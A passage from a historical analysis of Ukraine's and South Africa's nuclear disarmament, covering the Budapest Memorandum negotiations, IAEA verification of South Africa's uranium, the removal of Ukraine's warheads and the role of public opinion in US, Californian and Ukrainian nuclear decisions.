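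Sinovets and Budjeryn do not think these obstacles decided the outcome. Ukraine had the world's largest factory for intercontinental missiles, Pivdenmash, as well as nuclear scientists and about 300 kilograms of HEU. That was a better start than India, Pakistan or North Korea had before they built weapons. In their view, Ukrainian leaders gave up the option partly because they were not used to thinking about deterrence, which means threatening a terrible attack so as never to have to carry it out. When Kravchuk discussed missiles in a 1992 interview, he imagined one hitting a nuclear power station and concluded that such weapons should not exist. A foreign ministry paper in February 1993 listed deterrence last among the benefits of keeping the arsenal.

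Volodymyr Tolubko, a general and member of Ukraine's parliament who had commanded missile forces, was the only prominent advocate of a lasting nuclear deterrent. He wanted to operate the weapons jointly with Russia and seemed mainly concerned about deterring the United States. The foreign ministry objected that a joint force would tie Ukraine to Russia when it was trying to get away from it.

Some members of the Rada were interested in the more conventional argument that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to deter Russia. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993, and an NGO gave members a translation together with a reply by Steven Miller of Harvard. The next day they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of Miller's.

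The evidence that nobody seriously planned for a deterrent is also incomplete. Ukraine's defence ministry has not opened its files to Budjeryn. Kravchuk told her in 2017 that the government had never seriously considered taking control of the weapons, but Sinovets, citing her own 2016 interview with him, writes that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992. Money and the fear of isolation explain the decision well enough on their own, although a special Ukrainian way of thinking may have made it easier.

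### Whose weapons were they?

In September 1991 Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the democratic opposition, said that Ukraine was a rightful heir to Soviet property, including the nuclear weapons. The foreign ministry made this official policy in December 1992. In a memorandum, it told foreign embassies that Ukraine, as a successor to the Soviet Union, had as much right as Russia to become a nuclear state but had chosen to disarm.

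Ukrainians meant different things by ownership. For Kravchuk and the foreign ministry, it meant that Ukraine deserved payment and security guarantees in return for giving up its property. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister, who led the talks with Russia in early 1993, argued that Ukraine was already a nuclear state, in fact and in law. He wanted to keep the SS-24s until they wore out, to give the country time to find another source of security, but later said that he had never wanted a permanent deterrent.

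Russian diplomats rejected the claim in every form. They pointed out that the NPT has no category for a state that owns nuclear weapons temporarily. If Ukraine owned the warheads, it could not join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the treaty's 1967 cut-off prevented it from joining as a nuclear-weapon state. A 1978 international convention on the treaties of states that break up gave Ukraine a claim to inherit Soviet treaties. But the convention makes an exception where inheriting a treaty would defeat its purpose, as Budjeryn notes in Euromaidan Press' *Was Ukraine’s nuclear disarmament a blunder?*, and the NPT's purpose was to limit the number of nuclear states.

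Moscow accepted in practice that the missiles, silos and bombers, unlike the warheads, belonged to Ukraine, which also meant that Russia would not have to pay for destroying them. American officials tended to agree with Russia about the warheads but tried to avoid the argument. They did insist that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium inside, so Ukraine could be paid for the uranium without anyone having to agree that it owned the warheads.

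The dispute in the Rada grew more heated in 1993. In April, 162 of its 450 deputies signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state. In July the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons but ruled out using them. About a week later, the Russian parliament declared Sevastopol, the largest city in Crimea, to be Russian. Ukrainian deputies already suspected that Russia had not accepted Ukraine's independence, and many of them saw the weapons as insurance.

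### From the Lisbon Protocol to the Rada's conditions

The United States had a reason to settle the matter quickly. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which it had signed with the Soviet Union in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads. When the Soviet Union dissolved five months later, weapons covered by the treaty were in four countries. Russia wanted to be the Soviet Union's only successor under the treaty and make separate arrangements with the other three. Ukraine insisted on joining as an equal, and the United States eventually agreed.

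The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992. It made the four former Soviet states parties to START I in place of the Soviet Union. Article V committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time" and to begin the necessary steps at once. In an accompanying letter to President George H. W. Bush, Kravchuk promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years. James Baker, the US secretary of state, had to telephone Ukraine's foreign minister to overcome last-minute objections that the protocol was unequal.

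Ukraine gained more time and recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union, at least for START I. The December 1991 agreement had called for dismantling all the weapons in Ukraine by the end of 1994, but the seven years in Kravchuk's letter would begin only when START I took effect. In November 1992, Russia's parliament approved the treaty on condition that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the NPT first, so it could not take effect without Ukraine.

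Russia and Ukraine tried to settle the terms between themselves. In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced at Massandra, in Crimea, that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratification and receive reactor fuel in return. The agreement collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had given away too much, and the Russians accused one of his advisers of deleting the word "all" from the text.

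On 18 November 1993 the Rada ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol, but with conditions that contradicted them. It rejected the protocol's Article V, which obliged Ukraine to join the NPT. It also reasoned that Ukraine should make only partial cuts because START I required no more of the Soviet Union, and it set them at 36 per cent of Ukraine's launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. By Pifer's count, Ukraine would have kept about 1,100 strategic warheads. The Rada made their removal depend on security guarantees, money for dismantling and compensation for the uranium, including the uranium in the tactical weapons Ukraine had already given up.

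American and Russian officials refused to treat the resolution as ratification, and President Clinton called Kravchuk to complain. Kravchuk said publicly that Ukraine had to get rid of the weapons and that he would ask the next parliament to approve it. A former Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer that the resolution had in effect set out Ukraine's terms. Pifer wondered whether the president and parliament had coordinated, with the Rada making the demands that the diplomats could not. In 2019 he asked a former senior official, who avoided answering.

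### The bargain of January 1994

After Massandra, American officials decided that Russia and Ukraine would not reach a deal alone. Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow. It answered the four questions Ukrainian officials had been asking since 1992: how Ukraine would be secure without the weapons, how it would get the value of the uranium, who would pay for dismantling, and where this would happen.

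Ukraine made the least progress on security. The Rada had first demanded guarantees in April 1992. Baker did not want to make promises that other former Soviet states would also ask for, but his officials pointed out that some existing American promises would cover Ukraine anyway. He agreed to collect these in one document as long as it added no new commitments. In July 1993 Deputy Foreign Minister Borys Tarasyuk proposed a treaty. The Americans refused because a treaty would have needed Senate approval. They also avoided the word "guarantee", which they used for NATO allies, and spoke of "assurances". Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so before the signing the American delegation read a statement into the record that this word meant "assurance" wherever it appeared. The other two delegations confirmed this.

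Ukraine did much better on the uranium. Russia would blend the HEU from the warheads down to LEU and return an equivalent amount as reactor fuel, minus its costs. The annex to the statement set out the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel assemblies containing 100 tons of LEU, roughly what four or five large reactors use in a year, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads from its SS-19 and SS-24 missiles. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million from an earlier agreement to buy Russian uranium.

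Compensation for the tactical weapons was harder to settle because Russia had already taken them without paying. Russian negotiators were willing to cancel some of Ukraine's gas debts but feared that other former republics would want the same. They agreed to put the promise in a private letter from Yeltsin to Clinton and Kravchuk. The following month Russia and Ukraine set the sum at between $400 million and $520 million. Budjeryn estimates that Ukraine received more than $1 billion in compensation in total, roughly what the press had expected from the uranium when the presidents signed the statement, according to Deseret News' *3 way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*.

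The United States offered to pay much of the cost of destroying the missiles, silos and bombers through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress had created in 1991 to help dismantle Soviet weapons. At first the Americans refused to release any money until the Rada ratified the Lisbon Protocol, but in June 1993 they agreed to start paying as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. In the Trilateral Statement, the United States promised at least $175 million. By March 1994 it had committed $177 million and intended to add another $175 million over two years, according to a joint statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994).

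Finally, the warheads would go to Russia and the launchers would stay in Ukraine for destruction. Ukrainian scientists had wanted to dismantle the warheads themselves and use the uranium in Ukraine's reactors. Kravchuk had asked for American money for a dismantling plant, which, Sinovets points out, might also have helped Ukraine rebuild the weapons in an emergency. Instead, Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch its technicians dismantle the warheads. The public text gave the deadline for removing them only as the shortest possible time. Kravchuk gave the date, 1 June 1996, in another private letter because he did not want the Rada to know how fast the warheads would leave.

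Kravchuk had doubts about the deal and nearly backed out when Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January. Clinton told him that hesitating would put his welcome in Moscow at risk and could badly damage Ukraine's relations with the United States, and Kravchuk agreed to sign.

Three weeks later the Rada ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol again, this time without the conditions, by 260 votes to 3. It did not approve joining the NPT until 16 November 1994, after Leonid Kuchma, a former director of Pivdenmash, had replaced Kravchuk as president. The resolution, which passed by 301 votes to 8, described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. The American and British governments were prepared to overlook this but Russia was not, so diplomats worked into the early hours of 5 December on a note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Kuchma handed over both documents in Budapest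 that morning.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Kuchma, Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, then signed the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. Britain took part because it shared responsibility with the United States and Russia for administering the NPT. The first five of the document's six clauses each "reaffirm" a promise the three powers had already made. The Helsinki Final Act, mentioned below, was a 1975 declaration by European and North American states on how they should treat one another.

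| Clause | What Russia, Britain and the United States promised | Where the promise already existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | UN Charter |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over Ukraine | Helsinki Final Act |
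| 4 | To seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons | Assurance to all non-nuclear members of the NPT |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear state | Assurance to all non-nuclear members of the NPT |
| 6 | To consult, together with Ukraine, if questions arise about these commitments | New |

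The consultation clause mattered a great deal to Ukrainian officials, who had wanted a way to raise disputes. But it sets no deadline and does not say what should follow if consultation fails. Nothing in the memorandum commits anyone to defend Ukraine. The promise to go to the Security Council covers only nuclear aggression, so if another country invaded with conventional forces, Ukraine could only ask for consultations. Russia also has a veto in the Security Council, which made that promise of little use against the country Ukrainians worried about most.

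The memorandum's wording differs slightly from that of the Trilateral Statement. The pledge to refrain from force covered "any state" in the earlier text, while in the memorandum it names Ukraine. The memorandum also leaves out a sentence recognising that borders could change only by peaceful and consensual means, but this made little difference because the principle remained in the Helsinki Final Act.

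American lawyers had drafted the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum as political rather than legal commitments, but Ukraine treated the memorandum as a treaty, published it with its other treaties and registered it with the United Nations in 2014. Whether it was legally binding matters less than it may seem, because the UN Charter already prohibited Russia from attacking its neighbours. Ukraine lacked a commitment from the other signatories to take specific action if Russia attacked anyway.

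Ukrainian leaders understood this at the time. Shortly after the signing, Kravchuk, by then out of office, said, "If tomorrow Russia goes into Crimea, no one will even raise an eyebrow."

### Pressure and choice

Some American officials had thought that a nuclear Ukraine would be a useful check on Russia, but Baker wanted the Soviet Union to have only one nuclear successor, and nobody in the government challenged him. From then on, Washington and Moscow both wanted Ukraine to give up the weapons. Western governments warned that if Ukraine kept them, it would face isolation and sanctions and might even lose diplomatic recognition.

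Pressure alone did not work well. In 1992 the Bush administration talked to Ukraine about little except nuclear weapons, which Pifer believes made some Ukrainians value them more. The Clinton administration reviewed its policy in spring 1993 and began to offer economic aid and a broader relationship. *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament* (Shaw 2023), a review of Budjeryn's book, reports that Tarasyuk said Ukraine would have ratified START I much earlier if American policy had been different.

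Sinovets gives more weight to pressure than Budjeryn does, and adds an economic reason for Ukraine's loss of interest. Ukrainian factories had made most of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles, including those with multiple warheads. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The treaty threatened to end Russian orders and removed a reason for keeping the missile industry in its old form.

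Budjeryn maintains that Ukraine disarmed because of "the country it wanted to be", a European democracy in good standing with its neighbours, and that neither Western pressure nor compensation decided it. The order of events partly supports this. Ukraine committed in 1990 to becoming non-nuclear, before the United States was putting any pressure on it. The officials who reviewed the option of a nuclear force shortly after independence also found it unattractive on technical and financial grounds.

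But Ukraine needed Western acceptance to become the country it wanted to be, and Western governments made disarmament a condition of it. In a passage of her book that Shaw quotes, Budjeryn similarly writes that Ukraine needed other countries' acceptance too much to defy them. On this account Ukraine had a choice, but only among a few options whose consequences other governments had set. Ukrainian preferences best explain why the country gave up its nuclear weapons, while American and Russian pressure did more to determine when the weapons left and on what terms.

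### Was it a fair deal?

Budjeryn told Giacomo in 2022 that she considered the deal fair and did not think giving up the weapons was a mistake. Ukraine received compensation, help with dismantling and implicit recognition that the warheads had been its own to give up. Pifer also points to the aid, loans and partnership with NATO that followed in the 1990s, which he says would not have been possible if Ukraine had kept the weapons. The weapons were also losing value. Vitaly Kataev, a senior figure in the Soviet and then Russian arms industry, thought Russia should leave Ukraine to pay for its ageing missiles, because Ukraine would soon be begging someone to take them away.

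The opposite view became more common after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Andreas Umland, whose 2016 article Budjeryn set out to answer, suggested that a Ukraine that had kept its arsenal would now be a "much-feared nuclear power". This assumes that Ukraine, under sanctions and in the middle of an economic collapse, could have paid for launch control, new warheads and a force able to survive a Russian attack, and that Russia would have waited while it did so. Budjeryn thinks that Ukraine would probably have lost Crimea, and perhaps the Donbas region in the east, much earlier. Nobody can test either version, but Umland's depends on more things going well for Ukraine.

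Kostenko's criticism is harder to dismiss. After 2014 he still said that disarmament itself had been acceptable, and that the mistake was accepting too little money and such weak security commitments. Möser, the historian of South Africa's disarmament, reaches a similar judgement in the forum with Pifer and colleagues, calling the result a "hollow victory" for Ukraine's security. Pifer concedes that American and Ukrainian officials failed to foresee what Russia would do. He says the negotiations might have turned out very differently if people in Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion.

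Holding out won Ukraine more money but very little on security. The Rada's conditions of November 1993 helped Ukraine to win more American aid and payment for the tactical weapons, a subject Russia had previously refused to discuss. The security assurances in the Trilateral Statement were close to those that American officials had described to the Ukrainians in late 1992, and two years of further argument added only the consultation clause. Neither Bush nor Clinton was willing to take a defence treaty with Ukraine to the Senate, and there is no sign that another year's delay would have changed that.

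Budjeryn instead regrets that Ukraine's leaders neglected their conventional forces. In her essay for Euromaidan Press, she wrote that they knew the assurances were inadequate and should have used the goodwill they had earned to get Western help in building a modern army.

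## How the weapons were removed and the removal checked

Ukraine negotiated for two years over where its strategic warheads would go, who would monitor their removal and what it would get in return before the first one left in March 1994. South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, joined the NPT in July 1991 and disclosed 20 months later that it had built and destroyed them. Officials in Ukraine could check missiles and silos against an agreed list, while inspectors in South Africa had to work out how much weapons material the country had once had.

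### South Africa destroys the weapons first

Stumpf led the committee that organised the dismantling, and de Klerk appointed a retired academic to audit it. Technicians cut up or melted the sensitive parts. Armscor, the arms company that had built the bombs, melted down the HEU and sent the last of it back to South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) on the night of 5 September 1991, according to Stumpf. The country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

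The first inspectors, who arrived that November, therefore saw only uranium metal. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, recalled in a conversation published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, that the South Africans had melted the uranium into ingots, put it in a safe and declared it. Their declaration did not mention a weapons programme.

The government kept most of the programme's papers until March 1993. De Klerk ordered their destruction on 17 March, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the bombs, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents. Destroying the blueprints made it harder for a later government or a thief to build a bomb, but it also deprived inspectors of papers that would have shown exactly what South Africa had made.

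### Adding up the uranium

The IAEA normally checks that a state's declaration is correct by counting and measuring what the state says it has. Perricos said the agency had learned from Iraq, which had hidden a weapons programme, and from North Korea that this was not enough. In September 1991 the IAEA's members asked it to establish that South Africa's inventory was also complete, meaning that the country had declared all its nuclear material and plants.

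All the HEU that South Africa made came from one pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria. Enrichment sorts uranium-235 without creating or destroying any, so over the plant's lifetime:

uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed in = uranium-235 in the HEU + in the LEU + in the depleted uranium + losses

Enrichment separates natural uranium into enriched uranium and depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The uranium-235 in these two products should add up to the amount in the natural uranium that went in. If the total is smaller, either someone has measured wrongly or some enriched uranium is missing. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that an IAEA team made this comparison in 1992 and the amounts did not match.

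The most likely cause was the depleted uranium, which the plant's managers thought had little value and had never measured carefully. Yet Stumpf pointed out that the 270 or more cylinders of it held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. If they held 500 kilograms of uranium-235, a 5 per cent error would be 25 kilograms, the amount the IAEA assumes a state could use to make a bomb.

The team therefore also asked how much HEU the plant could have made. The AEC had at first offered only the plant's operating records. When the team asked for more, South Africa added records of uranium transfers and imports, and of the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The rules require states to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. They showed when the plant had stopped, including for almost two years after a technical failure in 1979. Technical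 reports explained chemical losses specific to the plant's design. After examining many thousands of records, the team reduced the discrepancy to a size that ordinary errors could explain.

| What inspectors compared | Result by September 1993 |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 that entered the pilot plant and uranium-235 that left it | Consistent, allowing for normal errors |
| HEU the plant could have made and HEU that South Africa declared | Consistent |
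| HEU that the AEC gave Armscor and HEU that Armscor returned | All of it came back |
| Identification numbers on surviving weapon parts and in the weapons' logbooks | Consistent |
| Natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme and came out | No records of what went in |
| Uranium-235 that entered and left a larger plant, which made LEU | Discrepancy remained, and inspectors gave it lower priority |

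Neither natural nor depleted uranium can form the explosive core of a bomb without enrichment, so the missing records of them matter less than they might seem to.

### What the inspectors saw and what they concluded

South Africa let the team visit every site it asked for. Stumpf described the policy as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out more than 150 inspections. But the AEC withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of foreign companies or governments that had sold it uranium.

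Inspectors could visit a site without learning what it had been for. In 1992 the team asked to see Vastrap, the old test site in the Kalahari. It found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, which its hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The team reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there, which was correct because South Africa had called off its test. But Stumpf later wrote that engineers had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the two test shafts in 1987, so the inspectors had almost certainly been standing above that shaft.

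After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA brought in weapons experts and visited the bomb factory, the storage vaults and an abandoned coal mine that had briefly held the first device. The CIA called this a new role for the agency.

The inspectors then asked South Africa to destroy any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal the design, and to keep the archive records for only three months in case of further questions. They counted an item as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions, recognise its function, or restore it faster or more cheaply than making a new one. They applied a similar standard to the test shafts, which workers blocked with sand and reinforced concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched. This definition of destruction accepts that South Africa could build a bomb again, and requires only that the old equipment would not make it easier.

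The IAEA's conclusions that September were equally modest. The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa had declared as much HEU as the plant could have made, and it saw no indication that sensitive weapon parts remained. The uranium finding is the stronger one. Someone could in principle have forged the records, but they would have had to make fifteen years of operating logs, transfer registers and electricity figures agree with one another and with the samples that inspectors analysed.

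That finding also counts against later allegations, reported by Taljaard (1995) in *Rightwing goes nuclear*, that South Africa had built 16 devices and that right-wing extremists had acquired up to 10 of them. Sixteen bombs would have needed more than twice the HEU in the six finished weapons and the unfinished seventh, and according to its records, the plant did not produce that much.

Stumpf complained that the investigation had put South Africa under unnecessary pressure, which in other circumstances could have derailed its disarmament. The government caused some of that pressure itself by leaving inspectors to explain a large stock of HEU without telling them about the bombs. The checks also lasted much longer than he expected. In 2002 South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. The IAEA first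 concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use in its statement for 2010, 19 years after the safeguards agreement, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen.

### Ukraine's warheads go to Russia

In February 1994 Ukraine and Russia agreed on monthly schedules for moving the warheads to Russia by rail and sending reactor fuel to Ukraine in return. The first shipment of warheads left on 6 March, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the American aid programme. About 60 warheads went that month, and the fuel began to arrive in April, after Ukraine had complained about delays. Because the warheads and fuel moved over the same period, neither government had to trust the other very far. If the fuel stopped,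 Ukraine could hold back the remaining warheads.

By mid-March 1995, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had together sent Russia 1,097 warheads, which was faster than START I required, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Ukraine's missile army sent 420 warheads during 1995. On 1 June 1996, President Kuchma announced that Ukraine's last warhead had gone to Russia, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ukraine Transfers Its Last Nuclear Warhead to Russia*. Kravchuk had promised that date in his private letter.

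Pifer writes that the Russian military considered letting Ukrainians watch the dismantling a nearly unprecedented concession, and that it settled the details directly with Ukraine partly because it did not want to discuss the work in front of Americans. In *'The Russians Worked Fast'*, a Ukrainian officer, Skipalskiy, recalled that Kyiv had asked to monitor every step of the work on the tactical weapons in 1992, but the Russians had not allowed its observers to do so. The 1994 arrangement did not include the IAEA. Russia was entitled to have nuclear weapons, so the purpose was to reassure Ukraine that the warheads would not return to service.

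### Missiles, silos and American money

The START I treaty covered missiles, silos and bombers, which are large, few in number and hard to hide. The parties exchanged data about them and admitted one another's inspectors. To eliminate a silo, Ukraine had to blow it up or dig it out and leave the site visible to satellites for 90 days. The treaty took effect in December 1994 and allowed seven years for the reductions.

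Crews lifted each missile out of its silo and drained it. In 1995 they removed nearly 3,900 tons of toxic propellant. The missile factory Pivdenmash and its partner bureau designed the plant that made the drained SS-19s safe.

In the late 1990s Ukraine transferred some SS-19s and bombers to Russia instead of scrapping them. In return Russia cancelled Ukrainian debt, and Ukraine counted the weapons as eliminated because they had left the country. The last item eliminated was an SS-24 silo, in 2001. Pifer and colleagues date the end of the process to December of that year, the treaty's deadline.

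The United States paid for much of this work through the Nunn-Lugar programme, also called Cooperative Threat Reduction, but the money was slow to arrive. By late 1994 the Pentagon had set aside more than $100 million for Ukraine but had spent about $4 million there that year. Ukraine's defence minister, Valery Shmarov, called the aid "totally unsatisfactory". Congress required open bidding for every purchase, so American officials needed exact specifications. Harahan describes a meeting where they tried to find out how many drill bits the Ukrainians wanted and in what size. Equipment then sat in port for weeks or months because nobody was there to sign for it.

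In December 1994 the two governments decided to hire one American company to manage the destruction of all the SS-19s. Ukrainian subcontractors would handle anything secret. Ukraine also insisted on housing for officers who lost their posts and on environmental surveys of the missile sites. The Ukrainian government kept paying the missile army's salaries.

The United States spent $630 million in Ukraine between 1994 and 2004, according to the Wilson Center's *With Courage and Persistance*, a summary of a talk by Harahan. That is about a fifth of the $3 billion that Ukraine's space agency had estimated it would cost to equip an independent nuclear force. The spending was a good bargain for the Americans, since the missiles and bombers had been built to strike the United States.

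### What each country kept

South Africa kept the HEU from its bombs. The AEC used some HEU as fuel for its research reactor and planned to dilute some to LEU. South Africa does not publish the size of its stock, but a widely cited outside estimate from 2015 put it at about 220 kilograms, enough for several bombs. IAEA inspectors monitor the stock, so the government could not easily turn it back into weapons unnoticed.

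The country also kept people who knew how to enrich uranium and build a bomb. It abandoned work on centrifuges, the most common enrichment machines, in 1991, but continued to develop laser enrichment under IAEA inspection. Parliament could not remove this knowledge, so it restricted its use with a 1993 law that made it a crime for any South African citizen to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

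Ukraine, by contrast, has given up its HEU, which it held separately from the warheads. It sent the last of it to Russia in March 2012, bringing the total removed since May 2010 to about 200 kilograms, according to The Moscow Times (2012). An American official said the final shipment alone was enough for one weapon.

Ukraine kept its reactors, its uranium mines and its missile engineers. The Pivdenmash factory later built satellite launch rockets, and Russia struck it with a new ballistic missile in November 2024. Ukraine has no plant to make the material for nuclear warheads, so it could develop missiles much more easily than warheads.

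In both countries, officials could check physical things much better than knowledge. Making HEU takes a large plant that uses a lot of electricity and leaves hundreds of tonnes of depleted uranium, and inspectors can check whether all the uranium-235 is accounted for. They can also count warheads, and satellites can photograph silos. But someone can copy a drawing without leaving a trace, and engineers still remember how the parts fitted together after their files are gone. Even if South Africa had kept a full record of the 12,000 documents it destroyed, no inspector could have shown that there were no copies. The IAEA therefore planned to keep using South Africa's standing invitation to visit any site from the old programme, so that it could detect early signs of a restart.

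## How far public opinion drove the decisions

Presidents, ministers, regulators and legislators made the decisions in all three countries, so the claim that popular will stopped these technologies needs evidence that public opinion caused those decisions. Public opinion causes a decision if officials would not have made it without public demand or fear of the voters. It permits a decision if officials have their own reasons and most people agree or do not care enough to object. It follows a decision if people make up their minds afterwards.

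Polls alone cannot show how far public opinion drove these decisions, because a majority that agrees with its government may have pushed it to act or merely gone along. How much people cared also matters.

### American views on reactors and plutonium

Most Americans supported nuclear power when Ford and Carter turned against reprocessing. In 1975 the polling company Louis Harris asked about 1,500 adults whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants, and 63 per cent were in favour and 19 per cent against. In 1976 the figures were 61 and 22 per cent. Ebasco, which designed and built power plants, paid for the 1975 survey, but public votes on nuclear power had similar results.

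Opponents of nuclear power had their biggest opportunity on 8 June 1976, when Californians voted on Proposition 15. It would have barred new reactors and gradually cut the output of existing ones unless Congress removed the legal limit on damages after an accident and two-thirds of each house of the state legislature found the reactors' safety systems and waste storage satisfactory. The measure lost by about two to one. Utilities and reactor manufacturers spent far more on the campaign than its supporters did, which may have widened the margin. That November, voters in Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected similar measures, most by similar margins.

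These results do not show what people thought about plutonium, and there is little sign that many voters had a view. Few people noticed when Carter promised in San Diego to stop the Barnwell plant, even though he was running for president. By election day both main candidates wanted to hold back reprocessing, so neither represented voters who supported Barnwell.

Congress, if anything, supported plutonium more than President Carter did. In 1977 it passed a bill authorising money for a breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. Carter vetoed the bill, but Congress kept funding the reactor until 1983, when the Senate refused to provide more money, mainly because of the cost. If votes in Congress count as the popular will, Carter's veto went against it.

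The people with strong views on plutonium were a fairly small number of scientists, lawyers and religious leaders. In March 1976 the National Council of Churches, which represented many of the country's Protestant and Orthodox churches, called for a moratorium on the commercial use of plutonium. A committee led by the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the microbiologist René Dubos had studied the subject for the council. Two months later environmental groups won their lawsuit over interim licences for plutonium recycling. In March 1977 a group of experts funded by the Ford Foundation advised deferring reprocessing indefinitely, which Carter did a few weeks later. Two of the group's members, Harold Brown and Joseph Nye, had joined his administration.

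Local protest came too late to explain the US decision to give up reprocessing. South Carolina's leaders had welcomed the Barnwell plant. Police arrested more than 200 people at the best-known demonstration there, in spring 1978, but by then the NRC had stopped considering the plant's licence. At West Valley, residents organised mainly after the plant had shut, to demand a proper clean-up.

Ford's advisers considered the voters, and their memo mentioned the ballot measures in seven states. A firm policy on reprocessing could help protect reactors, which most people supported. Carter's campaign also gave Ford a reason to announce something before the election. These pressures probably affected the timing of Ford's statement more than its content, because his advisers had separately concluded that reprocessing was not crucial.

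Public opinion allowed the American decision, but small organised groups had more influence because their lawsuit helped to delay the Barnwell plant before either president acted. Public support for new reactors fell after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, more than a year after the NRC's order.

### How a lost vote produced California's laws

Less than a week before Californians voted on Proposition 15, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder laws that legislators had passed as an alternative. One barred new reactors that required reprocessing until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a technology for it. Another barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of highly radioactive waste permanently. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground. The laws gave uneasy voters a reason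 to reject the stricter measure.

Legislators treated reprocessing as a service that some reactors would need, and they refused to allow those reactors until it was available. The reprocessing condition therefore in effect favored reprocessing, though it may look like an early public vote against it. The waste condition mattered much more, because an ordinary reactor can run without reprocessing. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after legislators declined to exempt it from the laws.

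Two utilities challenged the laws, but in 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the waste condition in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and cited Proposition 15 as evidence that safety was California's real concern. The justices agreed that safety was a federal matter, but they accepted the state's explanation that its purpose was economic. Without a permanent place for spent fuel, a reactor could have to close when its storage pool filled up, and customers would have to pay for replacement power. The justices declined to search for the legislators' true motives, and they did not rule on the reprocessing condition.

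In California, public pressure caused a restriction even though two-thirds of voters had rejected the measure that created the pressure. Voters in neighbouring Oregon turned down an anti-nuclear measure in 1976, but in 1980 they approved one that barred new reactors until a federal waste repository was ready and voters had agreed to the plant. These laws governed only reactors inside each state, so they gave Californians and Oregonians no say over a reprocessing plant in South Carolina.

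### Chernobyl and the pledge of 1990

Ukraine had a much stronger popular movement against nuclear technology. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station, north of Kyiv, and Soviet officials at first hid how serious the accident was. Budjeryn told Giacomo that Ukrainians blamed Moscow for the faulty reactor, the contaminated land and the cover-up. Their anger helped the independence movement unite people on civic and humanitarian grounds, whereas an appeal to Ukrainian ethnic identity might have divided them.

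Public anger over nuclear power directly affected Ukraine's reactors. On 2 August 1990 Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, banned the construction of new nuclear power stations, and it also voted to close Chernobyl. People had argued openly about nuclear power for years, and their elected deputies did roughly what many of them wanted.

Budjeryn (2016), in *The Power of the NPT*, found little if any public discussion of nuclear weapons in Ukraine before independence. The Soviet government kept its arsenal secret, and Ukraine had no defence ministry or army of its own, so even its leaders did not know exactly what was on their territory. Ukraine had no equivalent of the mass movement against Soviet nuclear tests that began in Kazakhstan in 1989. Kazakhstan's president closed the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991.

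The promise to become non-nuclear came from a few members of Rukh, the main independence movement. Ivan Drach, a poet and one of its leaders, proposed it while the Rada was debating the declaration of sovereignty in July 1990. Drach told Budjeryn that Chornovil had suggested it to him during a break. Kostenko credits another Rukh politician, Serhiy Holovaty, and other accounts name the lawyer Volodymyr Vasylenko. In the final text, Ukraine announced its intention to become a neutral state that would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons.

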